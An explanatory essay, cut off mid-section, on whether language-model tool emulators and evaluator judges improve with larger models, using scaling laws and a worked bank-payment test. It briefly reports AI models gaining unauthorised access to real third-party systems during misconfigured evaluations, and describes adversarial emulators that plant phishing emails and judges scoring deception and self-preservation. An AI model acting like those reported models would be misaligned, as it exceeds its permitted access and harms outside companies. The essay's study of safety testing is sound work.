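# Will language-model emulators and evaluators improve with future models?

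## What are language-model emulators and evaluators, and what is claimed about them?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a bank's payment interface or a file system, over several steps. To find out whether an agent is safe or competent, developers have to watch it use tools. A second language model, the emulator, can replace the real tools by writing the responses they would have given. A third, the evaluator or judge, can read the record afterwards and score what the agent did. Advocates expect emulators and evaluators to improve more or less by themselves, since both are language models and language models keep getting better.

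### One test from start to finish

Suppose a tester wants to know how carefully an agent handles money. The tester writes an instruction ("Pay my landlord, Mr Hale, this month's rent of £950") and describes three tools, one to search the saved payees, one to read the balance and one to make a transfer. Each tool is only a name, a one-sentence description and a list of the arguments it takes, with no code to implement it.

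The agent receives the instruction and the tool list, and first searches the payees for "Hale". The emulator receives that call, together with the tool descriptions and everything that has happened so far, and returns two payees, as a bank might: "J. Hale", last paid in September, and "J. Hale Lettings", last paid two years ago. The emulator generated these payees rather than looking them up in a database, and every later response has to be consistent with them. The agent asks for the balance and the emulator returns £1,200. The agent then sends £950 to J. Hale Lettings without asking the user which Hale is the landlord, and the emulator confirms the payment. If the agent checks the balance again, the emulator should return £250, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

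The payees and the balance are the hidden state, meaning the data behind a tool, only part of which appears in any one response. Fidelity is how closely the emulator's responses and state changes match the real bank's.

The evaluator receives the instruction, some criteria, and the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's actions and the responses it got. One criterion might be whether the agent risked a loss that the user had not accepted. The evaluator returns a verdict, usually with a reason. For example, it might judge a trajectory unsafe because the agent paid a recipient it had not confirmed.

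Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning*, put the same loop into symbols. Write $\tau$ for the trajectory so far. At step $t$ the emulator, a model $\Phi$, samples its response $e_t$:

$$e_t \sim P_\Phi(\cdot \mid \tau, \Omega_T)$$

Here $\Omega_T$ is a prompt that contains the tool descriptions and the user's real goal. When the run ends, the evaluator samples a score $r$ in the same way, from a prompt that also lists the tools a good run should have used. In their system $r$ is 1 if the run meets all the criteria, 0 if it meets most of them, and −1 if it meets hardly any or contains a severe error. A single model with 8 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) plays the tools, the user and the evaluator. The agent sees only $\tau$. In the landlord test, the evaluator's prompt can include which Hale is the landlord, while the agent has to find out.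 According to Tang and colleagues, this extra information is partly why a model can usefully evaluate an agent at least as strong as itself.

Many emulators have other components besides the language model. The prompt in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2026) includes a reference conversation and instructs the model to reuse its results where possible and otherwise invent reasonable ones. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) adds a lightweight mapping for each task to keep the same call, made in the same state, from returning different answers. In *ParaAgent* (2026), ordinary code first checks each call and occasionally injects a network failure, a model trained on real request-response pairs answers the valid calls, and a cache stores the answers. An emulator can therefore improve through better code around the model, even if the model is no larger.

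### Why emulate at all

Building a test environment by hand is slow. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which announced an open-source tool for testing models in emulated scenarios, notes that someone has to set up the environment, write the test cases and implement the scoring, and that the space of possible misbehaviour is vast. With an emulator, the tester writes a paragraph of plain English instead. The expense is greater in training, where an agent may make millions of tool calls. *GTM* (2025), which presents a general-purpose tool simulator, cites the price of those calls and the labour of integrating each interface. *ParaAgent* also cites instability and privacy. Its library holds 50,011 tool interfaces in 52 categories, so opening an account for each one would be impractical.

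Some dangers seldom arise in ordinary use, such as a fraudster emailing the agent false bank details for a landlord. *SafeAgent* (2025) simulates such events with a second, adversarial emulator. Its standard emulator receives the instruction, the trajectory and the current action. The adversarial emulator also receives a description of the risk and an order to make it happen. It might then produce an email with a phishing link, or put confidential data in a file that the agent opens.

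Live tests can also do harm. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems in four incidents during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) reports three more victims, and Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that a Meta model breached another company. The head of Irregular, which oversaw the tests, blames a configuration error, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

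An emulated bank has no connection to a real one that could be left open by mistake. When the model being tested makes a transfer, it writes a line of text, and another model writes the reply. But Bloomberg reports that the chief executive of the AI security company Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have argued that the best test of some models' hacking skill may be controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. They have a point about fidelity, because an emulated test misses anything a real system would do that the emulator does not.

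### Safety testing, training and ranking

People use emulated tools for at least three purposes, and a flaw that ruins one of them may hardly matter to another.

Safety testing aims to find out how an agent might cause harm before it affects real people. In Petri, one model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the tools. It improvises both and can roll the conversation back to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript, by default on 36 dimensions such as deception of the user and self-preservation. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research, and Meridian Labs, a non-profit, has now taken over its development. Other benchmarks use a language model mainly for scoring. *Agent-SafetyBench* (2024) runs agents through 2,000 test cases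 in 349 environments and has a model score each complete record. In safety testing, a single well-documented failure is useful whatever the average scores are, so missing a failure is much worse than raising a false alarm, which takes some time to read. The simulation also needs to be realistic. Early versions of Petri's auditor produced tools with names like "analyze_documents" and no hint of how they might work, and Anthropic acknowledges that Petri's tools are still not fully realistic.

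Emulators can be less accurate when they are used for training, where the agent learns from the emulator's responses and is rewarded according to the evaluator's score. Tang and colleagues argue that the emulator need not reproduce the world. If the agent asks for the weather in Seattle, it matters little whether the reported weather is true, as long as the agent picked the right tool, passed the right city and date, and read the answer correctly. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model entirely in environments that the same model emulated, and it generally did better than versions trained on annotated data or in environments built with proprietary models. The gains can start from a low score, though, as when a base version of that model rose from 0.00 to 7.88 on the multi-turn part of a standard tool-calling benchmark. Tang and colleagues also cite an earlier project, ZeroSearch, in which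 a 7-billion-parameter simulated search engine trained agents about as well as real search did, and a 14-billion-parameter one could do better. This hints that larger emulators train agents better, but the evidence covers only two sizes and one kind of tool.

Ranking only requires finding out which of several models behaves better. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors ran every model through 181 scenarios, and three judges scored each of the resulting 362 transcripts, for a total of 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were about level at the top. Anthropic warns against reading the scores as absolute rates, because they depend on how many of the scenarios could provoke the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. An error that affects every model equally doesn't change the ranking, but one that favours a particular model can. The first Petri release reported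 slight evidence that some judges favour their own model family.

### The evaluator's two kinds of error

Few researchers had systematically studied the use of language models as judges when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested them on chatbots' answers. They had models compare two answers, grade one answer alone, or grade with a reference solution. The verdicts of GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, as often as humans agreed with one another. But GPT-4 was sometimes inconsistent when the order of the answers changed. When the experimenters swapped two similar answers, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases.

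The models in that study are long out of date, but arguments for automatic judging still rely heavily on the 80% figure, which comes from a different task. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes any judge as a function. Its inputs are a mode of evaluation (one item, a pair or a whole list), some criteria, the item itself and perhaps a reference, and it returns a result, an explanation and feedback. In those terms, the landlord test involves one item and no reference, since nobody has written out the correct sequence of bank calls. Preferences between chat answers are weak evidence of how well a model would judge that test.

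Agreement is also the wrong number to look at when failures are rare. What a tester needs is a pair of numbers. The true-positive rate is the share of real failures that the evaluator flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound runs that it wrongly flags. Take 1,000 invented runs, of which 50 are really unsafe:

| | Evaluator flags the run | Evaluator passes the run | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
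| 50 unsafe runs | 40 | 10 | True-positive rate: 40/50 = 80% |
| 950 sound runs | 95 | 855 | False-positive rate: 95/950 = 10% |

This evaluator flags 135 runs, but 95 of those flags are false alarms. Counting every flag as a failure would give the agent a failure rate of 13.5%, when the true rate is 5%. The evaluator classifies 89.5% of the runs correctly, which is lower than the 95% accuracy of an evaluator that passes every run and so catches no failures.

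In Zheng and colleagues' paper, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements of answers to mathematics questions. It did so 6 times with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 3 times with a reference solution. If each judgement included one wrong answer, the true-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers caught, rose from 30% to 70% and 85% respectively. The sample is tiny, and the figures do not give the false-positive rate. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the changes to its prompt.

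### The claim

The expectation that emulators and evaluators will improve with future models rests on an argument of three steps:

1. Larger models, trained on more data with more computing power, have lower loss.
2. Lower loss makes a model a better emulator and a better evaluator.
3. So today's emulated tests will improve when testers swap in the next models.

Loss is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A lower loss means the model predicts better. The first step relies on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas like those Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020.

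The argument tends to appear as an assumption, as in the following two passages, neither of which mentions loss. Zheng and colleagues introduce their judges by saying that language models, as they continue to improve, show potential to replace human annotators. Anthropic writes that using "current AI systems as auditors" puts fundamental limits on Petri's tests, and the word "current" suggests that later systems will lift them.

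The argument depends mostly on the second step. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and responses from a bank's payment interface are a tiny fraction of that text. A model could predict the wording of a payment confirmation almost perfectly and still report the old balance of £1,200 afterwards, when the correct balance is £250. That error would barely change the average loss, but it would invalidate the test.

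The third step is ambiguous because "improve" can mean two things. If today's evaluator flags 80 of a fixed set of 100 unsafe runs and next year's flags 90 of the same 100, the evaluator has improved in absolute terms. But next year's agents will also come from next year's models. They may no longer pay the wrong Hale, but their failures may be harder to spot, and the new evaluator might flag only 70 out of 100 of them. It would then be better in absolute terms but worse relative to the agents it tests. The same could happen to an emulator that makes fewer mistakes per response, if agents take on jobs with ten times as many responses or get better at noticing that the bank is fake.

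Re-ranking a fixed set of old models requires only absolute improvement. Training may require less than that, if Tang and colleagues are right that a model can learn in a world it generates itself. Safety testing of new agents requires improvement relative to those agents. Even if scaling laws hold perfectly, they describe how a model's loss falls with its own size, data and computing power, and include no term for the agent being tested.

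## What do scaling laws predict, and do they cover emulation?

Scaling laws forecast a model's average loss per token, which researchers usually state in nats. If the model gave a probability of $q$ to the token that came next, its loss on that token is $-\ln q$, so the loss is 0.69 nats at a probability of 50% and 0.01 nats at 99%.

### The power laws of 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The training text came from about 20 million web pages (about 23 billion tokens) that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They varied the size and shape of the models and the amount of training text, and measured the loss on held-out pages.

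As long as nothing else was the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law in each of three quantities:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $C$ is the amount of computation in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day), used as efficiently as possible. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95, and using ten times as much computation multiplies it by 0.89. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as diminishing returns, with each doubling of model or dataset size reducing the loss by only a few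 per cent.

The trend was strikingly regular across six orders of magnitude in model size, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48.

The most encouraging result for emulation is that larger models also did better on kinds of text they had not trained on. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web. It was somewhat higher than on the training text, but it fell with model size along a nearly parallel line, so most of the improvement carried over.

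Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, which made it hard to say when to trust them. Their fits were poor for the smallest datasets. They also left open whether lower loss would make models better at useful tasks.

Kaplan and colleagues also knew that their scaling laws must fail somewhere, because a pure power law falls towards zero and no model can predict human text perfectly. If extended far enough, the laws for computing power and for data contradict each other, since the recommended way of training uses too little text to reach the loss that the compute law predicts. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and thought that point was many orders of magnitude away. Two years later, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about two-thirds of that computing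 power.

### The correction, and the loss that no model can remove

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study that produced Chinchilla. The models ranged from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Kaplan's team had used the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule (the plan by which a model's updates shrink during training) for every model. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made short training runs look less effective than they could be, so extra text seemed less useful than extra parameters.

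Fitting the schedule to the length of each run changed the advice. For ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same computing power as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher but over four times as much text. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text in a standard collection.

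They also fitted a formula with a new term in it:

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The constant, 1.69, is the irreducible loss. It estimates the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor because earlier text does not fully determine what people write next. The other two terms are reducible, one reflecting the model's limited size and the other its limited training.

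The constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of each dot in a published chart. Refitting the same formula gave an irreducible loss of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the error occurred because their fitting software had stopped too early.

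For a model with Chinchilla's size and amount of training text, the corrected formula predicts a loss of about 1.97 nats per token on ordinary text. Of that, 1.82 nats, or over 90%, is irreducible, meaning that no increase in model size or training text would remove it. The terms for model size and training text contribute roughly 0.08 nats each, so making Chinchilla infinitely large while keeping the same training text would have lowered its loss by only about 0.08 nats.

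The irreducible term also helps to explain why Kaplan's exponent is 0.076 and Hoffmann's is 0.34. Kaplan's is for the whole loss, while Hoffmann's is for only the part above the irreducible term. In the corrected formula, with unlimited text, the whole loss falls from 2.61 at 100 million parameters to 2.17 at a billion. A power law with no irreducible term, drawn through those two points, has an exponent of 0.08, close to Kaplan's. The match is partly luck, since the two teams used different text and counted parameters differently, but including a large irreducible term in the loss will always make the fitted exponent smaller.

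The exponent in a fitted scaling law can depend heavily on how parameters are counted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varies the parameter count by a constant, as happens when one researcher includes the vocabulary parameters and another leaves them out. The fitted exponent ranged from 0.199 to 0.481.

### The best case for the claim

An emulator receives a tool call and writes the response one token at a time. That is next-token prediction, the very thing that loss measures. Write $x$ for everything in the emulator's prompt, $P(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the real tool would return response $y$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the emulator gives it. The emulator's average loss on real responses then splits into two parts:

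$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln Q(y\mid x)\right]=\underbrace{H(Y\mid X)}_{\text{entropy of the true responses}}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}_{\text{divergence from them}}$$

The entropy depends only on the tool and on how much the prompt reveals. The divergence is the average of $\ln(P/Q)$ over the real responses. It is never negative and is zero only if the emulator's probabilities match the tool's exactly. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses the same split for text in general.

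This is an identity, so it holds for any emulator and any tool. When a tester swaps in a new model and keeps the same prompt, the entropy does not change, so any fall in the loss on tool responses is a fall in the divergence. Better prediction of the tool's responses is therefore closer imitation by definition, whereas for most tasks one has to argue that better prediction leads to better performance.

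Some evidence suggests that the loss on tool responses will fall as models grow, though this remains to be shown. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that loss follows a power law plus a constant for images, video, combined images and text, and mathematics problems. They interpret the constant as the entropy of the data and the rest as the divergence between the model and the data, on the assumption that an infinitely large model with infinite data would match the data exactly. They also found that larger image models were better at classifying pictures after some further training, even when their loss was already close to the floor. The last small reductions in loss may therefore matter a good deal. This may also be true of tool responses. Most of the tokens in a bank's response are formatting and only a few contain the balance,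 so getting the balance right may reduce the average loss only slightly.

Code is probably the most similar data in these studies to tool responses, because both have brackets, field names and strict syntax. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on code from GitHub and again found that model size and data should grow in nearly equal proportions. Between Gopher and Chinchilla, the loss on GitHub code fell by 11%, against 3.5% on general web pages. Some of the improvement could be due to leakage, because Chinchilla trained on far more text and may have seen more of the test material. Still, an advocate could reasonably expect predictions of structured text to improve at least as fast as predictions of prose.

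### What a tenfold lower loss would buy

Consider a tool whose response follows completely from what the emulator can see. In the landlord test, this would be a second balance check after the transfer of £950, when the prompt already contains the old balance of £1,200. The entropy is zero, so all the loss is divergence. Suppose the response is 200 tokens long. The probability that the emulator writes every token correctly is the product of its probabilities for each one:

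$$\Pr(\text{exact match})=e^{-200\,\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss per token. At a loss of 0.01 nats this is $e^{-2}$, about 14%. At 0.001 it is $e^{-0.2}$, about 82%. So a tenfold fall in an already tiny loss can turn an emulator that is usually wrong somewhere into one that is usually right throughout, before counting any errors that build up over a long run.

These values are geometric means over many responses, and the ordinary average can be higher. For example, if half the responses have no loss and the other half have a loss of 0.02 nats per token, the average loss is still 0.01, but the emulator gets 51% of responses exactly right.

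How often the emulator matches the correct response also depends on how it picks tokens and how its loss is spread across them. Suppose it gives each correct token in a 200-token response a probability of 99%, for an average loss of 0.01. If it samples from its probabilities, it will match the whole response about 13% of the time. If it always picks the most likely token, it will match every time. Now suppose it is certain of 199 tokens but gives the correct balance, treated as one token, a probability of only 14%, with the other 86% on the old balance of £1,200. Its average loss is again 0.01, but if it always picks the most likely token, it will report the old balance on every check.

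If the loss follows a power law with exponent $\alpha$, reducing it tenfold requires increasing the quantity being scaled by a factor of $10^{1/\alpha}$.

| Fitted law | What grows | Exponent | Growth needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, whole loss | Parameters | 0.076 | 14 trillion times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, whole loss | Training tokens | 0.095 | 34 billion times |
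| Hoffmann and colleagues, size term | Parameters | 0.34 | 870 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, data term | Training tokens | 0.28 | 3,700 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, size term | Parameters | 0.348 | 750 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, data term | Training tokens | 0.366 | 540 times |

Tang and colleagues' emulator has 8 billion parameters. Its successor would need about $10^{23}$ parameters under Kaplan's exponent, which is implausibly many, and 7 trillion under Hoffmann's, which is still a very large number. Hoffmann's exponent looks like the better guess for a deterministic tool, because such a tool has no irreducible loss, and the irreducible loss of web text is probably much of the reason Kaplan's exponent is so small.

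But using 870 times as many parameters shrinks only one of the two reducible terms. Shrinking both tenfold also requires more training text, and the computing power needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. That comes to about 400,000 times more computing power on Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, and over 3 million times more on the original fit. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a 400,000-fold increase would take eight years. Better algorithms and data could shorten this considerably, as could training a model specifically on records of tool use.

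Neither Kaplan's exponent nor Hoffmann's is based on measurements of tool responses, and the exponent depends on the data. Henighan and colleagues found 0.24 for photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, 0.13 for the same photographs at 32 by 32, and 0.16 for mathematics problems. A tenfold fall in reducible loss would take 15,000 times the parameters at 0.24 and nearly 50 million times at 0.13. Until someone fits a curve to the responses of real tools, defensible estimates of the increase needed will span several orders of magnitude, even without Kaplan's figure.

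### Tool responses are not web text

The parallel lines in Kaplan's paper suggest that improvements carry over to books and encyclopaedia articles, which people wrote for other people to read. The same may not be true of the responses from a bank's payment interface, which are quite different from that kind of text.

A model can also have lower loss than another on most kinds of text but higher loss on a particular kind. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Jurassic-1, an older model with well over twice the parameters, on 16 kinds of text. Chinchilla did better on 14 of them. Jurassic-1 did better on mathematics problems and on chat logs from a support channel for the Ubuntu operating system. The gap on the chat logs was large, with Jurassic-1 at 0.857 bits per byte and Chinchilla at 1.026. If the tool under test produced text like those logs, Chinchilla would be the worse emulator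 despite its lower average loss.

Model size may help least with obscure tools. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes that when the data term is much larger than the size term, adding parameters brings negligible returns. That seems likely for a payments interface whose real responses rarely appear on the public web.

The mathematics experiment by Henighan and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They trained models on computer-generated problems and then tested them on harder ones. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but models with the same score on problems like those in training did about equally well on the harder ones, whatever their size. A tool that a tester has just invented is in some ways like one of these harder problems, because no model can have trained on its responses.

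However, a tester can make up for some of the missing training data by putting documentation and sample responses in the prompt. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls steadily as a model reads further into a passage, and that larger models pick up patterns from less context. A larger emulator should therefore need fewer examples to learn how an unfamiliar bank formats its replies. But a low average loss does little to show whether the emulator will also get the account balance right.

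### Facts that the emulator cannot know

The second balance check was easy because the answer was already in the prompt. But for the first, if the emulator is standing in for a real customer's account, nothing in the tool description shows that the account holds £1,200.

Suppose the balance could be any whole number of pounds from 0 to 9,999, all equally likely. The best possible emulator gives the true figure a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is a loss of 9.2 nats. Over a 200-token response, this sets a floor of 0.046 nats per token, over four times the loss in the 14% example. The bank's own computer stores the balance, so it has no such uncertainty. The entropy in the formula is $H(Y\mid X)$, the uncertainty about the response given the emulator's input, so a model of any size would have the same floor.

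The tester can lower that floor by giving the emulator more information. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* notes that conditioning on more data never increases entropy. If the tester writes the opening balance into the prompt, or keeps it in a small database the emulator can consult, the 9.2 nats disappear even with the same model.

Many tests don't need the true balance. When the whole account is fictional, the emulator can give any plausible figure the first time and only has to be consistent afterwards. Exact match is then too strict a standard for the first response. The divergence is a better one, since it measures how far the distribution of the emulator's balances is from that of real balances. An emulator that gave every customer exactly £1,000 would score badly on it, and an agent might well notice. But if the test is meant to predict what an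 agent would do with a real company's files, or with today's search results, the missing facts matter and no future model will guess them.

### Judging is not imitation

The identity is much less informative about evaluators. A low loss on trajectories means that the model can predict what agents and tools will write next. A model could accurately predict that the agent will pay J. Hale Lettings without judging whether the payment is safe.

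Asking a model for the next token after "Verdict:" turns judging into prediction. Lower loss on verdicts would then mean closer agreement with the people who wrote them. If those people all overlook the same kind of failure, a model that imitates them better will overlook it more reliably. If graders split four to one over whether the agent should have asked which Hale was the landlord, the verdict has an entropy of 0.5 nats, and no model can achieve a lower average loss when predicting an individual grader's verdict. When a task requires a loss below its entropy, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* recommends redefining the task so that people keep the subjective part.

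An evaluator's accuracy can also change while the model stays the same, as it did when Zheng and colleagues changed GPT-4's prompt. Lower loss also does not improve every relevant skill. Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher on every kind of text tested and beat it on most exam subjects, but it scored slightly lower on formal logic and moral scenarios, both of which an evaluator might well need.

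### What changes from one generation to the next

So far, "a future model" has meant "a larger model", which was a fair approximation for several years. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT release was about a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed around $10^{27}$ operations of pre-training to continue the trend.

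GPT-5 didn't continue the trend. Epoch AI estimates that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. OpenAI had put its effort into post-training instead. Scaling laws describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training comes afterwards and shapes how the model behaves, often by rewarding it for good results.

Until recently, developers of most models used about a hundred times more computing power for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, made extra post-training much more worthwhile. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could now reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer who spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gets the performance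 that used to take $200 million of pre-training. Epoch AI warns that the estimate rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

Model size had begun to look like a poor predictor of capability even before GPT-5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

Under the corrected scaling-law fit, a new model with a tenth of its predecessor's pre-training compute, divided as well as possible between model size and training text, has about 50% more reducible loss. If tool responses followed the same law, an emulator's loss would rise from 0.01 to 0.015 nats per token, and its chance of matching a 200-token response exactly would drop from 14% to 5%. The new model could be better at coding and search, as GPT-5 was, and still be worse at raw imitation of a bank's tool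 responses. This is only a calculation from a formula, and better training data might cancel the increase in loss entirely. But it shows that capability can improve between generations while loss gets worse, and the argument for emulators assumes that the two improve together.

Post-training could make emulation better or worse. A model that reasons can work out that £1,200 less £950 leaves £250 before it writes the response. Scaling laws don't account for this, because they describe how well a model predicts the next token without reasoning first. When a response can be calculated from the prompt, reasoning could bring improvements that would otherwise require a vastly larger model, but it can't recover a balance that the prompt neither states nor implies.

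A model trained to be helpful may be less likely to imitate an unhelpful interface. Real tools return bare error codes, cut off long lists and leave fields empty. A model that explains the error or tidies the list is no longer emulating the tool accurately. A post-trained model's loss can still be split into entropy and divergence, but the scaling-law forecast no longer holds, because post-training rewards something other than the probability of the real response.

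Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. Almost a year before OpenAI released GPT-6, it predicted that the model would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total for much longer. It also listed possible obstacles, including shortages of good pre-training text and of environments for reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that uses rewards. Even if the forecast was right, the extra compute need not go to predicting text, and only compute used for that would move a model along Kaplan's or Hoffmann's curve.

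A new generation may include several models. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes GPT-5 as a family of models with a router that sends harder prompts to a "thinking" variant. A tester who swaps it in as the emulator has to choose a variant or leave the choice to the router. If the router chooses, the balances before and after the transfer might come from two different models, each with its own loss.

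## Does lower loss make a model better at a particular task?

Even if the next model has lower loss, a tester who switches to it needs it to be better at a particular job, such as keeping a bank balance consistent or noticing a payment to the wrong Hale. Researchers have studied the link between loss and performance mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. That link is much looser than the one between computing power and loss.

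### Most tasks did not follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed results that Gadre and colleagues had published the year before. Gadre's team had trained models of various sizes on several collections of web text, measured their loss and scored them on 46 tasks. Lourie and colleagues checked whether each task's score $y$ improved along a simple curve as the loss $L$ fell:

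$$y = a\,e^{cL} + b$$

This curve is a straight line when plotted against $e^{cL}$, so a researcher can fit it to small models and extend it to large ones. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted it closely. Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so the percentage depends on their judgement.

On the other 28 tasks, scores improved noisily, got worse as loss fell (inverse scaling), or followed one of three stranger patterns.

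In non-monotonic scaling, the score rises over part of the range and falls over another part. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, followed this pattern in Gadre's results but improved cleanly in a second set of models, from Magnusson and colleagues. The two teams used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer choices, and such differences were enough to change the shape of the trend.

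In trendless scaling, the score has no visible relationship to loss. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, looked trendless in Magnusson's models, but their losses covered only a narrow range. It did show a trend in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range. A missing trend may therefore only mean that the models' losses are too similar, which is a risk when comparing emulators of just two or three sizes.

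In breakthrough scaling, the score stays near chance and then climbs steeply. *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats tool use as a task of this kind. After fine-tuning on examples of tool calls, the paper's 1.8-billion-parameter models scored 22 to 24 on the tool-use benchmark T-Eval, and its 7-billion-parameter models scored 56 to 60. That is a large gain for four times the parameters, but two model sizes are too few to tell how sudden it was.

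The 39% figure is the share of tasks on which improvement was predictable. Models can also improve unpredictably, as they do on noisy and breakthrough tasks. For a tester who only wants to know whether the next emulator will be better, the concern is therefore the inverse, non-monotonic and trendless tasks. All 28 tasks without predictable improvement are a concern if the tester needs to know when an emulator will be good enough.

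The text used to measure the loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large collections of web text. On HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, both groups followed the same curve when the loss was measured on held-out C4 pages. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models were ahead with one measure of loss and behind with the other. The models and their task scores were the same in each comparison. A claim that an emulator does well for its loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which text was used. For an emulator, the obvious choice is a set of real tool responses.

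### Jumps that come from the scoring

One reply, from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), is that many breakthroughs are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring. If a metric gives credit only for completely right answers, steady progress will look like no progress followed by a jump.

In the landlord test, the emulator put 14% on the correct bank balance of £250 and the rest on the old balance of £1,200. Because it always picked the most likely token, it was wrong on every check. A successor that put 49% on the correct balance would also be wrong on every check, although its loss on that token would have fallen from 1.97 to 0.71 nats. At 51%, the loss would be 0.67 nats and the emulator would be right every time. Accuracy would therefore stay at 0% through most of the fall in loss, then rise to 100% over the last 0.04 nats. A metric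 that recorded the probability of the correct balance would show the improvement throughout.

Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, make the same distinction. Loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, whether or not a wrong token ranks above it. They measured the ranking directly across four model families and four datasets, and found that it also improves regularly with model size. This supports the case for emulation, because an emulator that always picks its top choice depends on the ranking.

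But Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some sudden improvements remained after a change of metric. Even when the original metric does explain the jump, a better one mainly helps the tester forecast it. The tester can watch the probability of £250 rise and expect a jump soon, but until it comes, the agent sees £1,200 on every check and the test is just as invalid.

### Holding the training data fixed

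A stronger reply comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They trained models of two very different designs, Llama (a transformer, the standard design) and Mamba (a state-space model), and added published models from other teams. This gave them over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each one they compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two were related by a shifted power law:

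$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

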